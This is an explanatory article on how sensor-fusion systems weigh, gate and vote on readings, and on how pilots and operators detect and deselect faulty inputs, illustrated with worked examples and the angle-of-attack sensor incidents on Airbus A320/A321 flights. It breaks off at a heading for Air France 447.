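# Human oversight of automated sensor fusion: detecting, discounting and auditing unreliable inputs

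## How machines combine sensor readings and what the supervisor does

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of the state of the world, such as the position of an aircraft or the distance to an approaching boat. Aircraft, warships, cars and drones rely on it because each kind of sensor has weaknesses. A camera measures an object's direction well but its distance badly, while radar does roughly the opposite. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to show how two position estimates, each accurate in only one direction, can be combined into one that is accurate in both. The result is called the fused estimate, and it may be a value, a track or a classification. An input is anything that goes into the fused estimate, including a track sent over a data link or a report from a person.

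The field has military roots. *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (Gutiérrez, Rampérez and colleagues, 2025) traces the first definitions of information fusion to 1988. It describes a model developed in the same decade by the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US defence body, as the de facto standard. The model has six levels, from the preprocessing of raw sources up to "user refinement", where the human is involved. In practice the human is a pilot, a watch officer or a drone operator, and part of the job is to catch wrong inputs. How they do this depends on what the machine does with its inputs, most of which can be shown with two sensors.

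### Two sensors and one distance

Sensors A and B measure the distance to the same object. A reads 100 m and B reads 106 m. Both have random errors, and the standard deviation is the usual measure of their size. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of a sensor's readings fall within one standard deviation of the true distance. A's standard deviation is 1 m and B's is 2 m.

The plain average, 103 m, treats the two as equally good, which they aren't. Throwing B away gives 100 m, and that looks sensible until one does the algebra. Pei, Fussell and colleagues (2017), in *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering*, show that even the poorer instrument carries useful information, and that the best estimate weights each reading in proportion to the confidence one has in it. They measure confidence through the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Give B a weight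 of w and A the remaining 1 − w. If the errors of the two sensors are uncorrelated, the variance of the fused estimate is

(1 − w)² × 1 + w² × 4

and it is smallest where its derivative, −2(1 − w) + 8w, equals zero. That happens at w = 0.2. The general rule, inverse-variance weighting, is that a sensor's weight equals one over its variance, divided by the sum of that quantity for all the sensors. Here A contributes 1 and B contributes 0.25, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the fused estimate is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 106 = 101.2 m. Its standard deviation is 0.89 m, a little better than A's alone, so keeping B was worth it.

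*State Estimation* (2026) derives the same kind of weights by a different method. If one of two thermometers has a third of the other's error variance, giving its reading three times the weight yields the temperature under which the two readings are most likely.

The calculation uses the standard deviations that the system has on file, without checking them against the sensors' actual errors, and those stored values can be wrong. Suppose B's readings scatter as before, but the system now has a standard deviation of 0.5 m on file for B, perhaps because a technician entered the wrong setting or because B's own software computes its error badly. One over the variance is now 1 for A and 4 for B, so the weights swap to 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, and the fused estimate becomes 104.8 m.

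The fused estimate has moved by 3.6 m, although neither reading has changed. Its stated confidence has also risen. The calculated standard deviation is now 0.45 m, but the real one is about 1.6 m, which is worse than sensor A alone. Engineers call this the overconfidence problem, and *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) attributes it to the weighted sum, where an overconfident estimate dominates the result. An input's influence depends on its assumed reliability, so a supervisor can face a bad fused estimate even when every sensor is performing to specification.

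### The residual and the gate

A system can test a reading before using it by calculating the residual, which is the difference between the sensor's reading and the reading the system expected. Much of the engineering literature calls this the innovation. If A's reading of 100 m is used as the expected value, B's residual is 6 m.

How unusual a 6 m gap is depends on how far apart two noisy readings should normally fall. The expected standard deviation of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two variances. With B's true variance, that is √(1 + 4), or 2.24 m, so the 6 m gap is 2.7 standard deviations. With the false variance, it is √(1 + 0.25), or 1.12 m, so the same gap is 5.4 standard deviations.

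A gate is a limit on the residual beyond which the system rejects a reading. With the gate at three standard deviations, B passes in the first case and the estimate of 101.2 m stands. In the second case B fails, so the system never reports 104.8 m. The gate detected the false precision because a sensor with a stated error of 0.5 m should almost never be 6 m off. This was partly luck. If B had read 103 m, the gap would again have been 2.7 standard deviations, and B would have passed and received 80 per cent of the weight.

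Setting the limit is a matter of judgement. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a wide, conservative gate that passes 99 per cent of sound readings. For a single measured quantity, that limit is about 2.6 standard deviations, which would reject B in the first case too, when nothing is wrong with it. Some systems show their users how close each input comes to the limit. ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, a manual page for a widely used open-source drone autopilot, describes a test ratio for each type of measurement. The filter uses the data if the ratio is below 1 and rejects them if it is above 1. Values under 0.3 are typical in flight with good sensors.

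A gap of 6 m shows that A and B disagree by more than their stated errors allow, but not which of them is wrong. This limitation of the gate matters a good deal for human oversight. The gate rejected B only because the example used A as the expected value. If A is wrong, the same calculation discards the good reading.

### The Kalman filter

On a moving vehicle, the expectation usually comes from the system's own prediction. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán invented in 1960, alternates between predicting and fusing, and consists mostly of the step described above.

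The fused estimate of 101.2 m has a variance of 0.8. If the object approaches at 10 m per second, the filter predicts 91.2 m one second later. The object may have changed speed, so the filter also increases the variance, say by 0.2, to 1. Sensor A then reports 92.2 m, which leaves a residual of 1 m. Since the prediction and the sensor have the same variance, the filter moves halfway, to 91.7 m, and the variance drops to 0.5. The filter then predicts the next second and repeats the process for as long as readings arrive. The fraction of the residual that the filter adds to its prediction, here one half, is the Kalman gain. Pei and colleagues show that fusing readings one by one like this loses nothing compared with storing them all and fusing them at once.

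Real filters estimate many quantities together. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* explains that a GPS position reading can correct the estimates of speed, angle and gyroscope error as well as position, because the filter tracks how the errors in these estimates are correlated. A bad reading can distort other estimates through the same correlations. According to the documentation of PX4, another open-source drone autopilot, incorrect magnetic field measurements can degrade the estimate of the vehicle's tilt.

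A filter that judges readings against a prediction can also reject a good reading because the prediction is poor. In *EKF2 Innovation Rejection*, a thread on the autopilot's discussion forum, a user raised the concern that if the prediction drifts far enough, the gate will reject valid GPS data and the drift will continue. According to the reply, when rejections persist, the filter lowers its confidence in its own prediction, which widens the gate until GPS data is accepted again. That solves the user's problem, but the widened gate would presumably also accept a false signal that persisted for long enough.

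### How an input goes wrong

Noise is the ordinary scatter in the worked example. A standard satellite navigation receiver's horizontal position typically has a standard deviation of 0.8 m, according to PX4. Averaging many readings reduces noise, and inverse-variance weighting handles it well but does not correct bias, an error that pushes the readings in one direction. For example, a drone's barometer, which infers height from air pressure, will show a changing altitude during a steady hover if the weather or the sensor's temperature changes. A filter can estimate and subtract such an offset if it has a steadier reference, and PX4 uses satellite height for this.

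A sensor freezes when its output stops changing with the quantity it measures. For example, the vane that measures an aircraft's angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) can ice up in one position and keep giving the same reading as the aircraft manoeuvres. Freezing is hard to detect early because the reading was correct when the sensor froze and stays nearly correct in steady flight.

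A reading can also be accurate when taken but out of date when it arrives. Gammelli and colleagues describe a radar measurement taken at 1.000 seconds that arrives at 1.030 seconds. If the object is closing at 100 m per second, a filter that uses the arrival time places it 3 m too far away. Stamping each reading with its measurement time and keeping a short history lets the filter insert late data at the correct point in the sequence.

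In a dropout, the readings stop altogether, as satellite positions do among tall buildings or under trees. A ground robot can track its position by counting wheel turns until the signal returns. Dropouts are the easiest failure for software to handle. PX4 stops using a satellite receiver that has published nothing for two seconds. According to PX4's documentation, choosing among sensors before the data reach the filter protects against lost data but not bad data.

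Spoofing means feeding a sensor a false signal that looks genuine. PX4 has a fault detector meant to catch both malicious and erroneous satellite signals by checking them against the vehicle's existing estimate. The detector cannot work at start-up because there is no estimate yet. According to the documentation, the operator should then see that the position on the map is wrong, disable satellite fusion and enter the correct position by hand. In the default mode, an operator who switches satellite fusion on in mid-flight while the data are faulty causes the vehicle to reset itself to the faulty position.

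The last type of failure is common-cause failure, in which one event makes several sensors wrong together. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an Airbus A320 in which water had entered two angle-of-attack sensors during a rinse three days before the flight. At about 32,000 feet the water froze and both vanes stopped moving. This kind of failure violates the assumption behind the weights, that the errors are uncorrelated. If sensor B were only a second copy of sensor A, fusing them would cut the calculated standard deviation from 1 m to 0.71 m without adding any information. Gammelli and colleagues recommend a more cautious formula, covariance intersection, when the designer does not know how the errors of two estimates are related. It keeps the stated uncertainty from shrinking without good reason, but it can't recover a right answer from two sensors that are wrong in the same way.

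### The supervisor's four tasks

The supervisor of such a system may have to notice a bad input, give it less weight, deselect it (remove it from the fusion), and check the record afterwards. These tasks require different information and skills, and someone can do well at one and badly at another.

Sensors can agree and still be wrong, as happened on a flight over Spain on 5 November 2014, described in an interim report by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015). An Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze, about a minute apart and at nearly the same angle. Several minutes later the co-pilot noticed that the speed scale was behaving oddly and disengaged the autopilot. An automatic protection against stalling, working from the frozen values, pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was descending at about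 4,000 feet per minute before the commander pulled the stick fully back and recovered. Meanwhile the flight control computers compared the three sensors, in a simple form of voting, and rejected the only working one because it disagreed with the other two.

The crew noticed the fault from its side effects. A coloured band on the speed scale rose too fast, and then the aircraft responded sluggishly to the stick. The failure message they reported to the ground was for sensor 3, which was working. A crew that relied on the message alone would have checked the wrong sensor, and one that waited for a warning about the other two might, through automation bias, have missed the fault entirely.

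They could hardly give an input less weight, because their switches could remove a data unit but not reduce its influence. Other systems allow this. ArduPilot has a setting for the assumed error of GPS positions, and raising it reduces the influence of GPS on the estimate. In the worked example, doubling B's standard deviation from 2 m to 4 m would cut its weight from 0.2 to about 0.06 and bring the fused estimate to 100.4 m. A person can also discount an input without adjusting the system, for example by treating a doubtful radar track as weak evidence when deciding what to do.

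Technicians on the ground, contacted by text message, first suggested looking up the angle-of-attack values and switching off unit 3 if necessary. The crew switched it off at 08:36, saw no change and switched it on again. At 08:52, after reviewing the values, the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. The crew switched off unit 2 at 08:59, nearly an hour after the trouble began, and the aircraft again flew level without a constant pull on the stick. The flight controls also dropped into a mode with fewer protections. The crew accepted this and landed safely.

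The recorded values from all three units showed what was wrong. The aircraft had automatically sent them to the technicians at 08:11, about forty minutes before anyone drew the right conclusion from them. The recorded data became even more important afterwards, because the manufacturer examined the three sensors, with BFU present, and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. Within about five weeks of the flight, Airbus and the European regulator had introduced a procedure in which crews facing this situation turn off two of the three units.

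Fault records help only if someone checks them properly. FlightGlobal reports that in February 2018 the crew of a Boeing 737-800 received alerts that its airspeed, altitude and angle-of-attack readings disagreed. A technician inspected the aircraft overnight but did not strictly follow the troubleshooting manual, and skipped a test that would have shown whether one of the computers had recorded a failure. The inspection missed the flaw in the angle-of-attack sensor, and a second incident of the same kind followed.

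### Who should do the weighing

One view is that the machine should weigh the sensor inputs by itself, because it can compute every residual many times a second and apply the same rule each time. Another is that the operator should see each source separately and be able to exclude one, because a person may know of a cause, such as ice or jamming, that does not show in the residuals. A compromise is to let the machine weigh the inputs but show the operator their quality, so that the operator can tell when to doubt the fused estimate.

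## The case for leaving the weighing to the machine

A fusion system applies the same rule to every reading within milliseconds of receiving it. People weigh evidence less consistently and more slowly. The crew of the A321 over Spain took nearly an hour from the first sign of trouble to make the switch that eased it. A driver, or a warship's crew facing a fast boat, has only seconds to act.

Weighing sensors can also require more judgements per second than any operator could make. In *Perception Beyond the Visible*, a statement of his research programme in robotics, Rohit Mohan (2026) argues that much of today's reliability comes from keeping robots in bounded settings with clean, well-calibrated sensors, and that everyday use does not provide those conditions. He proposes a network that estimates how far to trust each sensor, which would make perception "robust by design rather than only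 accurate in ideal conditions". One such network, which he built with colleagues at the University of Freiburg and the car-parts maker Bosch, sets a separate weight for the camera at roughly 33,000 positions around the vehicle, several times a second.

The military case concerns combat identification, which means establishing what a tracked object is before anyone decides to engage it. Farrell (2022), of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, writes in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* that people often do this by hand, from sparse or late evidence. Suppose a hostile track and a civilian one cross, and nobody can then tell which is which. If later evidence shows that one of them is civilian, the other must be hostile. Software can draw that conclusion at once, which shortens the time to a targeting decision. In Farrell's design, the software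 weighs the evidence and a person still makes the decision.

### Voting and consistency tests

The simplest method is to fit three sensors and use the middle reading. Suppose three angle-of-attack vanes read 4.0, 4.1 and 12.0 degrees. The average is 6.7, which matches none of them, while the middle value is 4.1. The third vane could read 500 instead of 12 and the result would be the same. If at most one vane is wrong, the middle value is either a right reading or lies between two right readings. Inverse-variance weighting does not guarantee this, because every input keeps some influence, however far off it is.

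Voting systems then usually compare each reading with the middle value. If a sensor differs from it by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the system stops using that sensor. The time limit keeps the system from dropping a good sensor because of a brief disturbance. Once the system has dropped one of three sensors, there is no majority if the other two disagree.

A consistency test extends the idea to any number of inputs by looking at all the residuals together. Suppose four sensors, each with a standard deviation of 1 m, put an object at 100, 101, 99.5 and 108 m. Equal weights give a fused estimate of 102.1 m, with residuals of about −2.1, −1.1, −2.6 and 5.9 m. The test squares each residual, divides it by the sensor's variance (here 1) and adds the results, giving 47.2. Ordinary noise would push the sum above 11.3 only 1% of the time, so something is wrong.

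To find the faulty sensor, the system leaves out one sensor at a time and repeats the calculation. The sum falls to 1.2 without the fourth sensor, well below the limit of 9.2 for three readings, but stays at 38 or more when any other sensor is left out instead. The system therefore drops the fourth sensor and reports 100.2 m. Satellite navigation receivers use a version of this test to find a faulty satellite. The test also works on inputs of different kinds if the system can calculate the expected reading for each.

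### Belief functions for conflicting evidence

When sources disagree about what an object is, a system can't average their answers as it could average two distances. Some systems use belief functions instead. Unlike ordinary probabilities, these let a source assign belief to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. A radar might assign 0.7 to "fighter" and the remaining 0.3 to "fighter or airliner", because that part of the evidence doesn't distinguish between the two.

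Suppose a second source puts 0.6 on "airliner" and 0.4 on "fighter or airliner". To combine the two sources, the system multiplies each belief of the first by each belief of the second and assigns each product to whatever both beliefs allow. "Fighter" gets 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, "airliner" gets 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and "fighter or airliner" keeps 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The remaining 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 pairs "fighter" with "airliner". An aircraft can't be both, so this product measures the conflict between the sources.

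An older method, the Dempster–Shafer rule, discards the conflict and scales up the rest until it adds to 1. Farrell shows the danger with a well-known example. One doctor is 99 per cent sure that a patient has migraine, another is 99 per cent sure of allergies, and each gives stroke the remaining 1 per cent. Stroke is the only diagnosis that both allow, so the scaling turns it into a certainty, even though the product of their figures is only 0.01 per cent. Farrell prefers the transferable belief model, which leaves stroke at 0.01 per cent and assigns the other 99.99 per cent to conflict. Farrell interprets that much conflict as a sign that the true diagnosis isn't on the list.

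It could equally be a sign that one of the doctors is wrong. The model has a separate rule for when at least one source is reliable but it is not known which. For the two doctors, this rule gives a 98 per cent weight to "migraine or allergies", which is vague but sensible. Farrell uses it when it is unclear which track a piece of evidence belongs to.

In the last step, the model turns beliefs into probabilities for a decision by dividing by the share of belief that is free of conflict. For the two doctors, this returns the probability of stroke to 100 per cent. The safeguard therefore works only if the decision-maker receives the conflict figure separately.

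A designer can also discount a doubtful source before combining it with others. If the second source above has a reliability of one half, its belief in "airliner" drops from 0.6 to 0.3, the other 0.3 moves to "fighter or airliner", and the conflict halves to 0.21. Wang and Qin (2026), in *ReSUL*, list recent methods that set discounts automatically, for example from the amount of conflict. Discounts based on conflict tend to penalise whichever source is in the minority, as a vote does.

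### Learned estimates of reliability

A camera facing a low sun may be useless in one part of the image and fine in the rest, so a single reliability figure for the whole sensor wastes information. In *UP-Fuse*, Mohan, Drews and colleagues (2026) combined a camera with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and trained a network to estimate the camera's reliability position by position. The network labels every point in the laser scan as road, car, pedestrian and so on, and separates each car or pedestrian from its neighbours, a task called panoptic segmentation.

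For training, the team takes a camera image and usually spoils a copy of it, for instance by changing the brightness, shifting the colours or blanking it out. An image-processing network turns both versions into numerical features, and the distance between the two sets at each position measures the damage. A small second network learns to predict this distance from the spoiled copy alone, since a vehicle on the road has no clean copy for comparison.

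On the road, the system converts the predicted damage d into an uncertainty of 1 − e^(−d) and reduces the camera's features by that fraction. Predicted damage of 0.1 leaves the camera about 90 per cent of its influence, and damage of 3 leaves 5 per cent. The system then adds the result to the lidar's features.

The team tested the network on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and compared it with three rival systems, IAL, LCPS and Panoptic-FusionNet. The team retrained the rivals with the same simulated camera failures to give them an equal chance to learn to handle them. Scores are out of 100.

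| System | Lidar-only version | Camera and lidar | Camera lost | Loss against lidar-only version | Loss against camera and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UP-Fuse | 74.9 | 80.7 | 73.7 | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| IAL | 77.0 | 80.1 | 72.4 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| LCPS | 72.9 | 79.3 | 68.7 | 4.2 | 10.6 |
| Panoptic-FusionNet | 72.7 | 76.6 | 67.7 | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Mohan sums this up as a drop of 1.2 points against about 5 for IAL. Both figures compare a fusion system that has lost its camera with a version that never had one, so they measure how much harm the dead camera does. UP-Fuse is clearly better on that measure. The total drop from losing the camera is 7.0 points for UP-Fuse and 7.7 for IAL, a much smaller gap. The lidar-only version of IAL also scores higher than UP-Fuse does after losing its camera, 77.0 to 73.7, so a vehicle that could recognise a dead camera and switch to a separate lidar network might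 do better.

In a more natural test, Mohan and colleagues trained all the systems on 630 daytime scenes and tested them on 15 night scenes. The three other systems scored 2.1 to 3.1 points below their lidar-only versions, while UP-Fuse scored 0.1 above its own. The night sample is small, but the result agrees with the earlier evidence. The reliability estimate works best for gross failures. The correlation between predicted and actual damage was 0.96 for a dead camera and 0.64 for altered colours.

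An input can be wrong and still contain useful information, which an operator loses by switching the whole input off. Wang and Qin tested a system on pairs of ordinary and thermal images in which the thermal image was out of position. The system makes several predictions: some from both images, one without the thermal image, one without the ordinary image, and one with the thermal image shifted back into position. A separate network estimates how much each prediction would reduce the error in each region and combines them accordingly. The system came first in ten of eleven test conditions. With the thermal image badly displaced, it scored 54.6 per cent on a standard measure of overlap with the correct labels, against 47.4 for the best competitor in its group.

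Apart from the night scenes, the faults in both studies were artificial, and the networks had trained on many of the same kinds. It is not known how well they would recognise a fault that nobody thought to simulate.

### When the majority is wrong

Suppose the true angle in the three-vane example is 12.0 degrees. The vote still gives 4.1 and rejects the only working sensor. A consistency test does the same, because leaving out the 12.0 makes the other two readings agree almost perfectly. Both methods find the largest group of inputs that agree, and both rely on most sensors being right.

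*Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010), by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), covers an accident near Perpignan involving an A320 whose angle-of-attack sensors had taken in water during a rinse. XL Airways Germany was about to return the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the crew were flying a programme of checks. According to extracts in a case study by James Albright, sensors 1 and 2 froze about twenty minutes after take-off at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, normal values for cruising flight. The monitoring system gave no warning because the two had stopped at nearly the same time and angle.

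About forty minutes later the crew decided to check the protections that prevent a stall. The manufacturer's programme placed this check at 14,000 feet, but they began it at about 4,000. They let the speed fall and, as two of the investigators wrote in *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), "somewhat passively, waited for the protections to trigger". The protections depended on the angle of attack, and they never came on because two vanes were stuck at cruise values. The stall warning sounded at 99 knots, close to the correct angle, which shows that the third sensor was working. A two-against-one comparison would produce this result, and the BFU found that the A321 over Spain six years later used such a comparison.

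The captain added full thrust and lowered the nose. But as the aircraft slowed, the automatic trim had moved the tailplane to its full nose-up position, and the trim stopped working when the flight controls changed mode. Nobody touched the manual trim wheel. The nose rose past 50 degrees, the captain lost control, and the recordings ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning. All seven people on board died. The frozen sensors were one cause among several. BEA also pointed to the improvised check and the crew's lack of training for such a flight.

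Engineers would reply that the machine should compare sensors with a different kind of measurement as well as with each other. The A320 already made one such comparison. One computer calculated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another from the take-off weight and the fuel used. When the two results drifted apart, a cockpit display showed a message to check the weight. The crew didn't notice it, and it wouldn't have shown them which sensor to doubt. Software could have used the same mismatch to flag the two frozen vanes as suspect. It could also have looked for readings that hardly changed during a climb to 39,000 feet and the descent that followed. But designers have to think of such checks before an accident, which is harder than describing them afterwards.

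### How much a second sensor helps

Suppose each of two sensors is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are wrong at once 0.01 per cent of the time (1 per cent of 1 per cent). Now suppose a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a cause that affects both, such as ice. That shared cause makes both wrong 0.1 per cent of the time. The remaining failures sometimes coincide by chance, which adds 0.008 per cent, so both sensors are wrong about eleven times as often as they would be if all their failures were independent.

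A third sensor of the same kind hardly changes this. If the sensors failed independently, all three would be wrong at the same time once in a million. If the shared cause affects all of them, that figure stays at 0.1 per cent however many sensors the designer adds.

To reduce shared failures, engineers combine sensors that fail for different reasons. If only 1 per cent of failures have a shared cause, two sensors are both wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time, which is close to the ideal. But this result depends on an estimate of the shared fraction, which is uncertain because common-cause failures are too rare to give designers much data.

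Automated systems can sometimes detect that their inputs are failing together. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed and made several sources unreliable. The flight control system rejected the data, disengaged the autopilot and switched to a mode with fewer protections. It worked as designed, but it left a startled crew to fly without reliable airspeed. If a system hands over control whenever its inputs fail together, the case for leaving the weighing to the machine doesn't cover the hardest moments. Some newer aircraft partly address this by calculating a substitute airspeed from other measurements, including the angle of attack, but this may not work if ice has also reached the vanes that measure that angle.

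### False signals to the dominant sensor

The more weight an input has, the more an error in it shifts the fused estimate. With the earlier weights of 0.8 for sensor A and 0.2 for sensor B, a 5 m error in A moves the estimate by 4 m, while the same error in B moves it by 1 m. An attacker who can deceive only one sensor therefore gains most by choosing the one with the most weight. The gate may offer little protection, because the expected value it checks readings against comes largely from that sensor's own earlier readings.

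Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, looked for this effect in five systems that combine a camera with radar. Using recorded drives, they applied eight kinds of disturbance to the camera images and three to the radar data, one sensor at a time. Moderate disturbances to the camera images were enough to badly degrade both object detection and distance estimation. Disturbing the radar data did much less harm, especially to detection.

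They attribute the difference to the systems' heavy reliance on detailed camera features, and to the filters and confidence weights that designers commonly apply to radar because its data are sparse. The systems therefore had better protection for the sensor they relied on less. UP-Fuse has a similar imbalance. Its fusion step can reduce the camera's influence almost to nothing but always keeps the lidar features in full, so it has no equivalent check on a false lidar signal.

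Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating the reliability of each kind of sensor separately, checking the sensors against each other, adjusting the sensors' weights as conditions change, and relying on the remaining sensors when one is badly degraded. These measures should make deception harder, but their protection is probably limited. In *SoK*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reviewed how sensors respond to signals they were not meant to measure, and concluded that combining several sensors cannot completely defend against such signals.

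### Rules that require several sources to agree

A common protection against a single false input is to sound an alarm or change a track's status only when k of n sources support it. This slows the decision, which has to wait for the kth source to agree.

*Decision Age* (Monzon Baeza, 2026) gives a formula for how old the evidence is when a fusion rule acts on it. If n sources each report every P seconds with a delay of d seconds, and the rule needs reports from k of them, the oldest report it needs has an average age of d + P × k/(n + 1) seconds. For six sources that report every 7 seconds with a half-second delay, that average is 1.5 seconds if the rule accepts any one source and 6.5 seconds if it requires all six.

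The analysis then simulates the approach to a port, with six sources (radar, ships' own position broadcasts, an ordinary camera, an infrared camera, a drone and underwater microphones) that each report every 1.5 to 10 seconds. Evidence counts as too old after 6.49 seconds, the time a boat at about 30 knots takes to cover 100 metres. The simulation varies only the number of sources the rule requires for a decision. When the rule requires four or fewer, the evidence is never too old. When it requires five, the evidence is too old in 14 per cent of decisions, and when it requires all six, in 62 per cent.

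If the ordinary camera fails, a rule that still requires five of the six sources has to wait for all five that remain, including the two slowest. The average age of the evidence rises from 4.2 to 7.1 seconds, and the share of decisions made on stale data rises from 14 to 62 per cent. Losing the slowest source, the ships' broadcasts, raises that share only to 31 per cent. In normal operation, the two cameras together determine the age of the evidence in only 2.1 per cent of decisions. That figure understates the value of the ordinary camera, which is the fastest source and lets the system act without waiting for one of the slow ones.

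Monzon Baeza proposes that buyers of such systems specify how often the evidence may be too old, and that they control the number k as strictly as the false-alarm rate. The rule could also be relaxed when a source drops out. With the intervals and delays in the simulation, requiring four of the remaining five sources brings the share of stale decisions back to 14 per cent, but having one less confirmation makes a false alarm more likely. Designers have to decide in advance whether to accept that risk for each source the system might lose, because an operator who learns of the failure as the boat approaches has about six seconds to change the rule.

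## The case for showing operators each source and letting them exclude one

A fusion system can weigh only the information that reaches it. A ship's officer may have heard a warning of satellite jamming ahead, know that a technician replaced an antenna that morning, or see that a headland is a mile south of its charted position. The officer can act on any of this only if the display shows each source separately and lets the officer exclude the doubtful one.

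Such knowledge can be worth acting on even when it is uncertain. Suppose the ship fixes its position by satellite, with a standard deviation of 3 m, and by radar bearings on the coast, with a standard deviation of 50 m. Inverse-variance weighting gives the satellite receiver 99.6 per cent of the weight. If someone spoofs the receiver and shifts its position by 1,000 m, slowly enough to pass the gate, the fused estimate moves by 996 m. Deselecting the receiver reduces the typical error to about 50 m, but loses a lot of precision if the signal was sound. Judged by average squared error, deselection is better once the chance of spoofing exceeds about 0.25 per cent. If the false signal could shift the position by only 100 m, the threshold would be about 25 per cent. A single credible warning could justify deselection in the first case but probably not in the second.

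Instead of excluding a source, the operator could enter what they know as a further input. *Human-aided multi-sensor fusion* (Chan, Ruspini and colleagues, 2005) proposed such a system, based on two variants of belief functions, with missile defence as the example. Entering evidence is less drastic than removing a source, but it requires the operator to express a hunch as a number, which takes longer than switching a source off.

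### Side-by-side readings and map layers

The oldest way to show separate sources is to put the instruments side by side. In an airliner, each pilot normally has an airspeed display fed by its own probes and computer, and a standby instrument gives a third reading. A pilot can compare all three in a couple of seconds. Other measurements are harder to reach. On Lufthansa flight 1829, an A321 flying over Spain, technicians told the crew to look up the three angle-of-attack readings through a menu on a control unit.

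Ships' officers compare sources on a map. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *NavEYE* that early systems overlaid radar on the electronic chart together with reports from ships' transponders, which broadcast a vessel's identity, position, speed and course. The two sources have different weaknesses. Transponder reports omit vessels that don't carry a transponder, and they are infrequent and sometimes get lost. Radar detects vessels that aren't transmitting, but waves and weather clutter the picture, and its positions become less accurate with distance. An officer who can separately switch the radar, transponder and fused-track layers on and off can see which source a fused track is based on.

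The gap between two symbols can also help identify the fault. If a ship is moving at 20 knots, a transponder report that is 30 seconds old puts it about 310 m behind its radar echo, along its own track. Delay can't explain a sideways gap, which points to a false position, a radar error or two vessels that the software has taken for one.

This clue disappears in the fused layer. Liu and colleagues' system gates the differences in latitude, longitude, speed and course between a radar echo and a transponder report, then chooses the pairs with the smallest overall mismatch. Two vessels sailing close together at the same speed could therefore end up with each other's names, and an officer who saw only the fused tracks would have little reason to suspect the error.

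### What deselection costs

Removing an input makes the fused estimate less certain and leaves fewer sources to check against each other. It can also make the estimate jump. Suppose a ship's fused position gives 90 per cent weight to the transponder and 10 per cent to the radar echo, and the two are 200 m apart. When the officer deselects the transponder, the track moves 180 m at the next update. If updates come every three seconds and the software calculates speed from successive positions, the ship briefly appears to be doing 117 knots.

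Liu and colleagues treat such jumps as a common defect of systems that switch from the fused track to a single source as soon as the other drops out. They propose fading out the old fused estimate gradually, which makes sense for a lost signal. But if the officer has removed the transponder because its position is false, a gradual fade would keep part of that false position in the track for longer, so a deselection control should probably cut the transponder's influence at once, even though the track will jump.

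Other functions may depend on the same input. A ship's transponder, for example, supplies its name as well as its position. On an airliner, removing air data can change how the aircraft responds to the stick. The Airbus A321 has three sets of rules for converting stick movements into control-surface movements. Under Normal Law, all the protections against stalling and overstressing the aircraft work. Under Alternate Law, only some work, and under Direct Law, none do.

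According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crew flying near Perpignan in 2008 did not know that ice had blocked their angle-of-attack sensors, so they had no reason to consider giving up any protection. The crew of Lufthansa 1829 did have to decide whether to give up protection.

### Lufthansa 1829

The two faulty sensors on Lufthansa 1829 froze at about 19,500 feet, where the air was at −35 °C, and their readings stayed the same for about an hour and a half. The readings, around 4.5 degrees, were unremarkable at first. They became dangerous because the stall protection cuts in at a smaller angle as the aircraft flies closer to the speed of sound. According to the manufacturer's analysis, which BFU reports, this limit had dropped to 4.2 degrees by the time the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot. The computers calculated that the aircraft was 0.3 degrees over the limit and lowered the nose.

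Normally, nose-down movement lowers the angle of attack and the protection stops pushing. A frozen vane doesn't register the change, so the computers kept commanding more nose-down movement. The commander held the aircraft level by pulling the stick back to command a larger angle, but had to keep pulling. Airbus later warned operators that at higher speeds even a full pull might not be enough.

The computers' logic also explains why the first deselection failed. As long as units 1 and 2 counted as valid, the computers that control the elevators calculated with only those two and kept the third for comparison. They rejected unit 3 about a minute after the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, and from then on switching that unit off could not affect the elevators.

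Switching off unit 2 worked, although the frozen sensor 1 was still connected. With unit 3 already rejected, the loss of a second unit put the aircraft into Alternate Law, which turned off the stall protection. The crew had disabled the function that was acting on the measured angle of attack, without correcting the measurement. The automatic trim and the autopilot then worked again, and the crew spent the remaining hour learning how the aircraft behaved in this state and preparing to land.

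The flight supports the case for showing sources separately, because people found a fault that the comparison between sensors had got backwards. But it also suggests that a crew might struggle to do this alone. The two pilots had no procedure that fitted the problem, and resetting two other computers changed nothing. They depended on technicians, who had themselves first suspected the wrong unit. The pilots also had time, because they could hold the aircraft level while they waited for replies.

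The procedure Airbus introduced after the flight removes much of this difficulty, because a crew that switches off two units doesn't have to work out which sensor is right. *A320 OEB Blocked AOA probes* (2012), a thread on a pilots' forum, quotes an earlier bulletin for blocked angle-of-attack sensors that used the same method. Crews following that bulletin lost more than the Lufthansa 1829 crew did. They had no autopilot, automatic thrust or flight directors (guidance bars on the main display) for the rest of the flight, and were not to increase speed or altitude. A forum is a weak source for the details of a procedure, but the quoted text shows why a crew might hesitate to switch off the units.

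### Air France 447

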